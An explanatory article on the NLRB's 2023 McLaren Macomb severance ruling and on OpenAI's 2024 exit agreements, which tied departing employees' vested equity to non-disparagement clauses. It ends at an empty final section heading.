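# The McLaren Macomb ruling and OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

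## What the 2023 ruling prohibits

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, or "the Board"), the US agency that decides cases under the National Labor Relations Act, issued its *McLaren Macomb* decision on February 21, 2023. Under the ruling, an employer breaks federal labor law by offering a departing worker a severance agreement with a broad non-disparagement or confidentiality clause, even if the worker never signs it. A severance agreement is a contract that gives a departing worker pay or benefits in return for promises. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to say negative things about the employer, even if they are true. A confidentiality clause of the kind at issue is a promise not to reveal the agreement's terms or existence.

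The employer in the case was a hospital. The ruling became relevant to the AI industry in May 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned.

### Whom the Act covers and who enforces it

The 1935 Act covers most private-sector employees, with or without a union, according to the NLRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It excludes government employees, farm laborers, independent contractors and, with narrow exceptions, supervisors. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 29*, a supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment to hire, discharge, discipline, reward or direct other employees, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight. A job title does not determine whether someone is a supervisor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act*. Advanced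 training does not exclude a person from the Act either, because the statute defines a "professional employee" as a kind of employee, one whose work is mainly intellectual and requires knowledge usually gained through long specialized study.

Section 7 gives employees the right to form and join unions and to engage in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". Activity is concerted when employees act together, and the NLRB's *Interfering with employee rights (Section 7 & 8(a)(1))* extends the term to a single employee who tries to start group action or brings a group complaint to management. Concerted activity is protected when it concerns their interests as employees, though employees can lose the protection through misconduct. For example, Section 7 covers two colleagues at a non-union company who compare salaries, and workers who complain together to a newspaper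 about their hours.

Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers "to interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees in the use of those rights. The Board and the courts apply an objective test, asking whether the employer's conduct reasonably tends to coerce. The actual effect does not matter, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The NLRB has two separate parts, according to its *Who We Are* page. The Board itself has five members, whom the president appoints to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and it decides cases much as a court would. The General Counsel, also a presidential appointee, investigates and prosecutes cases independently of the Board. A case begins when someone files a charge at a regional office, normally within six months of the event. If the charge has merit and the parties do not settle, an administrative law judge hears the case and issues a first decision.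 Either side can appeal to the Board, and then to a federal court of appeals. A judge's decision sets precedent for other cases only if the Board adopts it, according to the NLRB's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions*. A later Board with different members can overrule the Board's precedents, as happened twice in three years on severance agreements.

### The furloughs and the two clauses

McLaren Macomb runs a hospital in Mount Clemens, Michigan, with about 2,300 employees. In August 2019, a unit of about 350 service employees voted for a union. The following March, Covid-19 rules stopped elective and outpatient procedures, and the hospital temporarily furloughed 11 workers from that unit, who mainly greeted patients and visitors at the surgery center. In June 2020, it ended their employment by making the furloughs permanent and offered each of them severance pay for signing an agreement.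 It did not tell the union about either step. All 11 signed. The NLRB's *McLaren Macomb* (2023) records payments ranging from $288 to $6,941.45 and totaling about $29,000.

For this money the workers released the hospital from legal claims over their employment and its end, and accepted the two disputed clauses. The confidentiality clause barred them from disclosing the agreement's terms to "any third person", except to a spouse, to legal and tax advisers, or when a court or agency compelled disclosure. The non-disparagement clause barred statements to the hospital's employees or to the public that "could disparage or harm the image of" the hospital, its parent company, its affiliates, or any of their officers, directors, employees and agents. It had no end date. A worker who broke either clause faced a court injunction and liability for the hospital's damages and attorney fees. The paragraph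 with the non-disparagement clause also required workers to keep proprietary information secret, but the Board did not rule on that requirement.

### The Baylor test

Administrative law judge Robert Ringler found in August 2021 that the two clauses were lawful. The Board's precedents left him little room to rule otherwise. Ringler knew those precedents well, because in the first of them the Board had reversed one of his own decisions.

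That case was the NLRB's *Baylor University Medical Center* (2020). A Texas hospital had fired an employee, Dora Camacho, and four days later offered her more than $10,000 to sign a separation agreement. She refused and filed a charge. The agreement would have barred her from assisting or taking part in other people's claims against the hospital unless the law compelled her to. It would also have required her to keep information about the hospital's finances and personnel confidential, and barred her from making negative remarks. Ringler had found the first two clauses unlawful. The Board found that the hospital could lawfully offer all three.

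The Board did not lay out its reasoning as a numbered test. Laura Bandini did so later, in *Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to the Respondent's Exceptions*, a 2026 filing on behalf of a General Counsel who wants the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb*. On that reading an offer was lawful if it met three conditions:

1. The agreement was voluntary. Nobody had to sign it to keep a job, and Camacho had in fact turned it down.
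2. It applied only to conduct after employment, and had no effect on the terms of the job or on benefits the worker had already accrued. Whatever the employer owed anyway, it still had to pay to those who refused.
3. The employer made the offer without coercive circumstances. It had not illegally fired the person for protected activity, for instance, or discriminated against others for using their Section 7 rights.

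Eight months later, in *IGT d/b/a International Game Technology* (2020), the NLRB applied this reasoning to a maker of gaming machines. Workers whose jobs the company had eliminated could get two weeks' salary, extended health cover and help finding work if they agreed not to "disparage or discredit" the company. The Board upheld the clause by two votes to one, even though it had already found that the company had illegally refused to bargain over subcontracting and had threatened workers with a loss of overtime. The majority reasoned that those violations did not count because they did not show discrimination against people for using Section 7 rights. So the third condition was easy for most employers to meet, and an employer that met all three could offer the clause without the Board examining what the clause forbade.

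### Why the majority overruled it

In 2023 the Board's Democratic majority overturned both decisions over the dissent of its lone Republican, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump-Era Leeway on Severance Pact Terms Toppled by NLRB* (2023). The majority consisted of Lauren McFerran, who had dissented in *IGT* and was now chairman, and Members Gwynne Wilcox and David Prouty.

The Board majority started from the ordinary test under Section 8(a)(1), which does not depend on the employer's motive or on whether the coercion works. It reasoned that someone who has promised not to criticize a company, and would owe damages for breaking that promise, has a reason to stay silent however well the company has behaved. As an example, the majority cited *Clark Distribution Systems*, a 2001 Board case in which a former employee had signed a promise not to assist claims against the company. When a Board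 agent called him during an investigation, he declined to help because he feared losing his severance pay and being sued.

The majority objected to both of the hospital's clauses. The non-disparagement clause did not define disparagement. Under a 1953 Supreme Court decision, public criticism in a labor dispute keeps its legal protection unless it is disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue, and the hospital's wording covered far more than that. It applied to any labor issue at the hospital, with no time limit. As written, it even covered a statement that the hospital had violated the Act. The confidentiality clause similarly barred workers from telling anyone that the agreement contained an unlawful term. Its exception for compelled disclosure was of little use, because people who file charges with the Board do so by choice. The clause also kept the 11 workers from advising former colleagues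 who might later be offered the same agreement.

The majority reasoned that workers are not entirely free to sell these rights, even at a price that suits them. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that individual contracts cannot waive the Act's protections wholesale, because the Board enforces them in the public interest. Because the Board cannot open cases on its own initiative, it depends on people who come forward, and an employer that buys one worker's silence may also deprive others of a witness.

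It follows fairly directly that offering the agreement (the "proffer") is itself the violation. The offer makes severance money conditional on giving up rights, and employers usually make it on a take-it-or-leave-it basis to a worker who has just lost a job. The majority argued that if a violation required a signature, employers would have an incentive to try unlawful terms on everyone, and the Board could step in only after a worker had signed and then dared to complain.

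The Act still covered the hospital's workers, even though they had already lost their jobs. Its definition of "employee" is not limited to the staff of a particular employer, and the Board has applied Section 7 to former employees since at least 1947.

The least settled part of the decision is how much an employer may still ask for. The majority wrote that a surrender of Section 7 rights is unlawful unless "narrowly tailored", but declined to define the phrase. It pointed only to older cases in which the Board had approved releases. Workers in those cases gave up only their own employment claims that had arisen by the date of the agreement. An ordinary release is therefore safe, but employers have little guidance on how to write a lawful non-disparagement clause.

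The majority presented the ruling as a return to the law before 2020. It did restore the earlier method of reading the clauses, but its rule on confidentiality is stricter than the one *Baylor* had replaced. In *Shamrock Foods* (2018), one of the precedents the majority was restoring, the Board had accepted a clause that barred disclosure of an agreement's terms to almost anyone. The majority overruled that part of *Shamrock Foods* in a footnote.

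### Kaplan's partial dissent

Member Marvin Kaplan, who had voted with the majority in both 2020 cases, agreed that the hospital had broken the law. He considered the offer coercive even under *Baylor* because the hospital had bypassed the union. The Board therefore had no need to replace the old test, he argued, and anything the majority added about employers with clean records was dicta, meaning remarks that go beyond what the case requires and are not binding.

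Kaplan also disputed the history, noting that in each of the three older cases where the Board had found an offer unlawful, the employer had done something else illegal too. He thought severance agreements were less coercive than work rules, since a worker can be fired for breaking a rule but loses only money the employer never owed by refusing severance. He warned that the new standard would make unlawful any clause that someone could possibly read as limiting Section 7 rights, even if a reasonable employee would not read it that way.

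The majority conceded that the agreement would also have failed under *Baylor*. It denied that this made its holding dicta, because a Board that followed *Baylor* would never need to examine a clause's wording. It also replied that in the older cases the Board had judged the agreements on their text, separately from the employer's other conduct. The reasoning in those cases supports the majority. But none of the cases it cited had found a violation by an employer that had otherwise acted lawfully, and neither did *McLaren Macomb*. That left the new rule open to challenge when the case reached the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*.

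### What the hospital had to do

The Board ordered the hospital to rescind the permanent furloughs, offer all 11 workers their jobs back within 14 days, compensate them for lost earnings and other foreseeable financial harm, and bargain with the union on request. Most of this followed from the hospital's failure to bargain, which all four members had found unlawful. The remedy for the clauses was much lighter, requiring the hospital only to stop presenting agreements that contained them and to post a notice saying so for 60 days. The order included no fine. An employer that offers unlawful clauses but commits no other violation therefore risks fairly little under the Act beyond losing the use of those clauses.

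### The General Counsel's memo

On March 22, 2023, a month after the decision, General Counsel Jennifer Abruzzo issued *Guidance in Response to Inquiries about the McLaren Macomb Decision* (2023), also known as memo GC 23-05, to tell the agency's regional offices how to answer questions about the ruling. The memo was guidance for prosecutors and showed employers which cases her office was likely to bring, but it had no force as law and could not bind the Board or its judges. A successor later withdrew it. Some of its answers restate the decision, but in others Abruzzo wrote "I believe" and went further than the Board had.

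She said the ruling did not ban severance agreements. Employers could still offer them, and could include a release of the worker's own past claims, as long as they left out overly broad terms. She also addressed some questions the Board had left open. A confidentiality clause might be lawful if it protected trade secrets or proprietary information for a limited period and for a legitimate business reason. A non-disparagement clause might be lawful if it covered only defamation, meaning statements that the speaker knows to be false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. A worker's request for a broader clause made no difference, because she considered the rights public.

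Many employers add a savings clause, a sentence stating that nothing in the agreement limits the worker's legal rights. Abruzzo thought such a clause could clarify a vague term but would not necessarily make an overly broad one lawful, because workers get a mixed message from a sweeping ban followed by a general disclaimer. She preferred a specific list of rights and suggested nine items, including discussing wages with co-workers and taking complaints to a government agency.

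The memo also covered agreements from before February 2023, because Board decisions apply retroactively by default and the Board had made no exception for this one. The six-month limit on filing charges might protect an employer whose offer was older than that. But Abruzzo believed that keeping an unlawful clause in force, or trying to enforce it, was a continuing violation that a worker could challenge at any time. She advised employers to tell former employees in writing that the overly broad clauses were void. If an employer did so, her office might drop a charge that concerned only the offer. Regional offices would generally seek to strike the unlawful clauses and keep the rest of the agreement, so a worker who had signed would not ordinarily have to return the severance pay.

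The ruling does not cover supervisors, with a narrow exception from a 1982 Board decision, *Parker-Robb Chevrolet*, which protects a supervisor who refuses to break the Act on the employer's behalf. For example, a manager fired for refusing to hand out unlawful severance agreements would have a claim. Abruzzo added that offering a supervisor an agreement meant to keep them from taking part in a Board proceeding could also be unlawful. Neither situation covers an ordinary manager who accepts severance in exchange for a promise to stay silent.

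She applied the same reasoning to offer letters and any other communication to employees, where overly broad terms could also violate the Act. She also named other severance agreement terms that might interfere with Section 7 rights: non-compete clauses, bans on soliciting or poaching former colleagues, releases that cover future claims, and duties to cooperate with the employer in investigations. The Board had not ruled on any of these in *McLaren Macomb*.

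## How OpenAI's exit agreements put earned equity at risk

The workers in *McLaren Macomb* were offered money that the hospital did not otherwise owe them, whereas departing OpenAI employees had to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the practice on May 17, 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Five days later, Vox published her second report and some of the company's documents.

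### How the equity worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units rather than ordinary shares. A unit gives the holder an interest in the future profits and losses of Aestas, a holding company that OpenAI controls. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the rules for these units. On the standard schedule, a quarter of a grant vested after the first year and the rest in monthly installments over the next three years. Vox reported that tech workers tend to regard vested equity as theirs for good, much like salary already in their bank account.

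Holders could not sell their units freely because OpenAI had no publicly traded stock and the Aestas agreement barred any transfer without the company's consent. In practice, staff could cash out only through a tender offer, a sale that OpenAI arranged between unit holders and approved buyers. OpenAI had held just three by June 2024, the first in mid-2021, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

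The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI four kinds of power over a leaver's vested units:

- Cancellation for refusing to sign. Leavers who did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days lost all their units, with effect from the day they left. They also had to repay any distributions they had received since then.
- Cancellation after removal. OpenAI could cut a person's units to zero if it removed them for cause, or because it decided in good faith that their full membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. A few technical grounds had the same effect.
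- Forced sale. OpenAI could buy out a leaver at any time, at fair market value.
- Control of tender offers. OpenAI decided who could take part, how many units they could sell, and at what price.

Piper described the removal clause as covering anyone the company terminated. The text is narrower, because losing a job was a ground for removal but not for cutting units to zero. Still, the "materially adverse" ground left a lot to OpenAI's judgment, and a public critic could reasonably have worried about it.

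The 60-day rule required a release of past claims and did not mention criticism of the company. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and the one OpenAI used covered much more than past claims.

### What leavers had to sign

The published papers include a letter and a General Release that OpenAI (2024) prepared for an employee who had resigned. The letter gave the employee 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain" vested units, but the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. Piper found the seven-day limit in two cases she reviewed. When one employee asked for another week to go through the documents, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

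The release offered no severance pay. An employee who signed it was only allowed to keep units that had already vested. In exchange, the employee gave up any legal claims against OpenAI that had arisen so far and made two promises of silence.

The non-disparagement clause barred the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The ban also protected the company's officers, directors, employees, investors and affiliates. It had no end date and no general exception for true statements. The confidentiality clause required the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and made the employee liable if any of them disclosed the terms.

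An employee who broke either promise faced an injunction and a claim for damages and legal fees. OpenAI could also take back the equity, so even an employee who had signed could lose it years later by criticizing the company.

Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The confidentiality clause in this release covers the terms and the settlement amount but does not mention the agreement's existence. However, Vox published three versions of the paperwork, and their wording may differ.

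Both clauses made an exception for rights that employees cannot legally waive, including "protected concerted activity" under the National Labor Relations Act. The release also let employees file charges with government agencies and give them information, although employees gave up any money they might win that way. To use these exceptions, departing employees needed to know what the Act protects, and they had a week to find out.

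### Signing and refusing: an example

Suppose an employee receives 1,600 units and resigns after two and a half years. By then 62.5% of the grant, or 1,000 units, has vested. The other 600 lapse whatever the employee does. Suppose the vested units would have sold for $2 million at the last tender offer.

If the employee signs within the week, they keep the 1,000 units, and OpenAI may let them sell some at the next tender offer. In return, they can never publicly disparage the company. If they write a critical article five years later, OpenAI can begin arbitration in San Francisco and ask for damages and the return of the units.

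If the employee refuses, the offered release lapses after seven days. Unless the employee signs another release that OpenAI accepts, the Aestas agreement cancels all 1,000 units when the 60 days end. The employee is free to criticize OpenAI but has lost $2 million, and must still keep company secrets under the confidentiality agreement staff sign when they join.

After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his units in the new papers that Vox reviewed. It warned instead that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other chances to sell. In the example, the employee who refuses would still own 1,000 units but could not sell them without OpenAI's consent. As Piper pointed out, OpenAI could block people from selling and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

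### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the exit agreement. In online comments, he estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain free to criticize the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He added that confidentiality obligations from his employment still limited what he could say.

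Kokotajlo left believing he had forfeited the units. OpenAI has since said that it never canceled anyone's vested equity, including that of people who did not sign. If so, he had not lost the units. The threat was no less effective, because departing employees had to decide within days, based on the company's documents.

### OpenAI's apology and reversal

OpenAI did not respond to Piper before the May 17 report. Afterward, a spokesperson told her that the company had never canceled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

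The next day, May 18, chief executive Sam Altman apologized in a social media post. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and wrote that it should never have been there. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He repeated that OpenAI had never used the provision and said a team had been fixing the standard paperwork for about a month. He also invited worried former employees to contact him.

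In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

On May 22 OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The next day it told former employees in a memo that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements* quotes a report by CNBC, which also saw the memo, that OpenAI would not enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation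 terms they might have signed.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew

OpenAI admitted that the provision existed and apologized for it, but did not admit that its leaders had knowingly used it to keep people quiet. The documents raise doubts about whether those leaders were unaware of it. Altman signed the Aestas agreement on April 10, 2023, and is the only person named on its signature page. The exit letter carries the names of Kwon, then general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people. The release names chief operating officer Brad Lightcap as its signatory. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized again but did not answer directly.

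Altman may well have signed the Aestas agreement without noticing the 60-day rule, because the document runs to more than 50 dense pages. It is harder to believe that Kwon overlooked the condition in the letter, because he was the company's top lawyer and the letter is short and states the condition in one plain sentence. But nobody has published a message or memo from before 2024 in which either of them discusses the clauses.

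The dispute resurfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in the case. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, the researcher Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of company practices and how involved he was in them. As a former insider's sworn opinion, this carries some weight, but Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's case was about OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the verdict does not settle what Altman knew about the exit papers.

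### Who remained bound

OpenAI did not release former employees from non-disparagement clauses that were mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to disparage them. It did not publish their names or how many there were. Bloomberg reported only that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

At first it was hard to tell how many people OpenAI had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from around the end of May 2024, counted more than 500 former employees who might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being free to speak. Several of the others worked on AI policy or AI safety evaluations, where a secret promise not to criticize OpenAI could be a conflict of interest. The post suggested that people who were free to speak should say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest more informative.

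Piper replied in the comments that she was confident OpenAI had withdrawn the agreements widely. About half a dozen former employees whom she had interviewed before the release all told her they were now free. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no email. She wrote that the people with mutual clauses included OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but could get a release by asking. Her evidence is better than a count of public statements, since most people have little reason to announce their release. One former employee explained that he had hesitated to mention his because he thought he was still forbidden to reveal that the agreement had existed.

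The emails left some legal doubt. Beth Barnes, who runs research at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote that OpenAI had released her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms but not from the whole agreement. She was unsure whether the email had legal force, because the agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides. Still, OpenAI would find it awkward to enforce a clause after telling people in writing that it would not.

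Barnes also questioned how much the clause had mattered. It had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity, and she had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was still allowed. In her experience, researchers hold back mainly because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal power of AI companies over people they work with, and a wish to be seen as neutral. Others may have felt more constrained by the clause, but her account fits Kokotajlo's remark that he was not fully free to speak even without signing.

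*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three employees whom OpenAI fired in 2026 accused the company of punishing them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI replied that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The dispute is about why they were fired and provides no evidence of how the earlier exit agreements worked.

### Access to tender offers

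The May 2024 memo promised that people would keep their units, but many staff still worried about whether they could sell them. In late May, one former employee asked the company whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell. The company had not answered when CNBC reported on the matter in June.

OpenAI already treated former employees less favorably than current ones when they sold equity. Former employees typically sold months later, and in at least two tender offers they could sell no more than $2 million in units, compared with $10 million for current employees. Those who had joined competitors were excluded from the tender offers and had to use separate, direct sales. OpenAI said that including them would have required it to share sensitive financial information with them.

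Some employees also asked whether OpenAI could use its power to force a sale at fair market value to buy their units for nothing. When they received the units, they had to file a tax form that put the grant's fair market value at $0. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0. It also told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. This did not address the main complaint, about who counted as eligible and how much they could sell.

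OpenAI gave way on most of these points later in June. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), the company gave current and former employees the same sales limit and opened its tender offers to people who worked for competitors. It also promised not to force sales at fair market value, and to rewrite the documents. Current employees kept priority if holders wanted to sell more units than investors had agreed to buy. OpenAI did not say whether former employees could join "donation rounds", in which staff gave vested equity to charity for a tax benefit. The reported changes also did not remove OpenAI's power to decide who takes part in a tender offer.

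The new rules applied to the next sale. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened its terms for former employees, and that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he held. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation.

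## Whether the ruling reached OpenAI's agreements, and whether it will last

OpenAI's release contained the same two kinds of clause that the Board had found unlawful 15 months before the agreements became public. Yet hardly anyone used the ruling against the company. A few online commenters mentioned it, and they also noted that it is limited mainly by its focus on employees' rights to act together over their work and its exclusion of managers. No labor lawyer appears to have published a detailed argument that the ruling applied to OpenAI, and no Board charge over the exit agreements appears to have become public.

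The lawyers who did comment mostly had other objections. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California attorney and one of the four employment and labor law experts Piper consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". In the online thread *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a self-described lawyer posting as Vilfredo's Ghost argued that the agreement was "completely unenforceable" because contract law generally does not let one side surprise the other with new terms. The poster cautioned that they had not seen the contracts and were not licensed in California, whose law governs the release.

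### Which leavers the Act covered

The ruling protects any non-supervisory employee, as the law firm O'Melveny's *NLRB Tackles Separation Agreements* (2023) explains. A research engineer at OpenAI who managed nobody would therefore have been protected, regardless of salary. A team lead who chose whom to hire, or whose hiring recommendations the company usually followed, would not have been.

Many researchers fall somewhere in between. An engineer who interviews candidates for a hiring committee probably keeps the Act's protection if the committee decides independently. The case is harder for someone who assigns work to junior colleagues, because it depends on how much independent judgment the job involves. Two people could sign identical releases and only one of them might have a claim. Senior staff, who often know the most about a company's decisions, are the most likely to have no claim.

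### Which criticism the Act protects

In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Act protected employees who distributed a union newsletter opposing a state "right-to-work" provision and criticizing a veto of a higher minimum wage. The Court reasoned that employees may try to improve their lot as employees through politics as well as through their own employer. But it accepted that at some point the link between an activity and employees' interests becomes too weak for the Act to protect it.

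The other limit comes from *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the decision on disloyal criticism that the Board cited in *McLaren Macomb*. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station handed out leaflets that attacked its programs without mentioning the dispute. The Court upheld their dismissal.

Under these decisions, former OpenAI employees who joined with colleagues to criticize pay or workplace hazards would have had a strong claim to protection. So would those who warned current staff about the exit terms, since the 60-day rule determined whether people kept part of their pay. A public warning that a future AI system could cause a catastrophe would have a weaker claim, because it concerns everyone and has little to do with the writer's interests as an employee. A warning that didn't mention working conditions would also resemble the technicians' leaflets.

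The Act would still protect some speech about AI risk. If several employees wrote that OpenAI punished people for raising safety concerns, they would be complaining about discipline at work, even if their motive was concern about AI risk. Former employees may also have more freedom than current ones. Bandini cites a 2011 Board decision that treats the limit in *Jefferson Standard* as part of a current employee's duty of loyalty, which ends with the job. The limit in *Eastex* would still apply, and most of what Kokotajlo wanted to be free to say about OpenAI's handling of advanced AI probably fell outside the Act.

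He could still have benefited from the ruling, because under *McLaren Macomb* the Board examines the clause rather than what a particular worker plans to say. A clause broad enough to forbid complaints about pay is unlawful even if the worker who wants it removed has none.

### A debt forgiven in return for silence

The closest decided case involves Leena Mammen, a doctor who joined a North Carolina radiology practice with a $50,000 signing bonus. The practice treated the bonus as a loan to be forgiven monthly over a year. When she resigned in July 2023, she still owed $25,000. The practice offered to forgive the debt if she released her legal claims, promised not to disparage it and kept the agreement secret. She did not reply or repay the money, and she filed a charge.

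In *Valley Radiology, P.A.* (March 2026), administrative law judge Robert Giannasi found the offer unlawful. The practice had conceded that *McLaren Macomb* settled the matter and wanted the Board to overrule it. Giannasi ordered the practice to offer Mammen an agreement without the two clauses, but did not require that agreement to forgive her loan. He reasoned that the violation lay in the clauses, and that canceling the loan would change terms she had accepted when she took the job.

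The practice took the case to the Board. In her May 2026 brief for General Counsel Crystal Carey, Bandini agreed that the ruling should be overturned and proposed replacing it with an explicit-waiver test. A severance agreement would break the law only if it expressly waived Section 7 rights and the waiver was not narrowly tailored. Workers could still release their own existing claims, but an employer could not make them promise to stay out of other employees' Board cases or give up claims over future events. General bans on disparagement and disclosure would normally be lawful.

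Mammen's non-disparagement clause would still be unlawful because of one of its exceptions, which let her give truthful information in an "administrative proceeding" if a subpoena or court order required it. Bandini infers that the clause otherwise barred Mammen from helping the Board voluntarily, and writes that it would have been lawful without the exception.

### OpenAI's release under the three tests

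Unlike Mammen, who stood to escape a debt, a departing OpenAI employee stood to lose something they had already earned. This difference matters more under some tests than others.

| Test | Mammen's agreement | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|
| *McLaren Macomb* | Unlawful, as Giannasi found | Probably unlawful, but its exceptions give OpenAI an argument |
| Baylor test | Lawful, according to Bandini | Probably unlawful, because refusal put vested units at risk |
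| Explicit-waiver test | Non-disparagement clause unlawful, confidentiality clause lawful, according to Bandini | Probably lawful |

OpenAI's best defense under *McLaren Macomb* is that its release makes exceptions for Board charges and protected concerted activity, which the hospital's clauses did not. But a departing employee had to know the law to use these exceptions, and Abruzzo had warned that a general disclaimer might not make a broad ban lawful. Giannasi found Mammen's confidentiality clause unlawful even though it allowed disclosures permitted by "applicable law". He did not discuss those words, however, so his decision is weak evidence that a general disclaimer is not enough.

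The release also had a broad clause requiring secrecy about the company's "proprietary information", which it defined to include staffing, practices and contract provisions. In *Shamrock Foods*, the Board had found a similar clause unlawful because it treated "personnel or corporate information" as confidential. A departing employee could easily have read OpenAI's wording as a ban on discussing working conditions, though the exception for concerted activity applies to the whole release.

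*Baylor* is usually the easier test for employers, but OpenAI would have had more trouble with it than most. The test assumes that an agreement does not affect accrued benefits, and OpenAI's release offered only units that had already vested. By contrast, Bandini concludes that Mammen's agreement passes partly because it did not affect accrued benefits.

OpenAI could reply that the units had always been conditional, since the Aestas agreement required a release from everyone who left. This is only partly convincing, because that condition did not mention a promise of silence. The point is untested, though, since none of the main cases under *Baylor* involved an employer that threatened earned pay. OpenAI later warned that a former employee who did not sign could not join future tender offers. That warning is harder to classify, because he would have kept the units and OpenAI had always controlled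 who could sell.

Under the explicit-waiver test, the threat to equity would probably make no difference. The release contains no express promise to avoid the Board or to stop acting with colleagues, and it states the opposite in several places. Bandini presents her test as more protective than *Baylor*. That is true for Mammen, but the test would probably protect OpenAI's former employees less than *Baylor* would, because it depends on an express waiver and gives little weight to what the worker loses by refusing. Bandini would still not let an employer enforce a lawful clause unlawfully, for instance by suing a former employee for testifying to the Board.

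### Deadlines and remedies

An employee who received the release in spring 2024 normally had until that autumn to file a charge over the offer. The most useful precedent for a later charge is Murphy, Prouty and Mayer (2026), in *Prime Communications, LP and Spencer D. Smith*. Smith, a financial analyst at a Texas phone retailer, resigned in November 2019 after the company told him to quit or be fired. He accepted $5,000 in exchange for promising not to make negative remarks about the company, "whether true or untrue", and not to contact its employees. He filed his charge in January 2023, more than three years after signing.

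The Board upheld administrative law judge Eleanor Laws's finding that the company had broken the law by issuing such agreements and keeping them in force. Neither she nor the Board discussed the six-month limit, so the case supports Abruzzo's theory of a continuing violation but doesn't settle it.

On that theory, the time limit for filing a claim began to run for most people when OpenAI's emails of May 2024 released them from the non-disparagement clause. Laws did not accept a general assurance that Smith's employer gave the Board's regional office, because Smith had received no individual notice. OpenAI did write to former employees individually, but Barnes understood her email to leave the rest of her agreement in place, which would include the promise to keep its terms secret. A former employee in her position might still have a timely claim over that promise, and so might someone with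 a mutual non-disparagement clause.

A worker who won such a case would gain little. The Board ordered Smith's employer to cancel the overly broad wording, tell everyone who had signed, and post a notice. The General Counsel had asked for a remedy letting workers recover legal costs if an employer sued them under an unlawful clause, but Laws said only the Board could change its remedies, and the Board did not do so in this case. Laws also noted that such an order leaves an employer free to write a narrower clause. OpenAI could in principle have allowed former staff to discuss working conditions while still forbidding them to disparage its models.

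Within about a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI had done most of what the Board would have ordered, while Smith waited more than three years for his decision. A Board case might have achieved more only on equity. Giannasi refused to give Mammen a benefit she had no prior right to, but an order to restore canceled units would only have returned what a former employee already had. Since OpenAI says it canceled no units, nobody had reason to ask for such an order.

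A former employee could also raise the ruling as a defense if OpenAI tried to enforce a clause. The outcome would be uncertain, because the release sends disputes to private arbitration and courts do not always follow the Board. *Examining McLaren Macomb employment law landscape*, a law firm's review, describes a case in which a court rejected a worker's attempt to use the ruling to void a separation agreement. The worker had not explained which terms were unlawful, and the court added that the Board's decision was "non-binding".

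### The ruling in court and under a new Board

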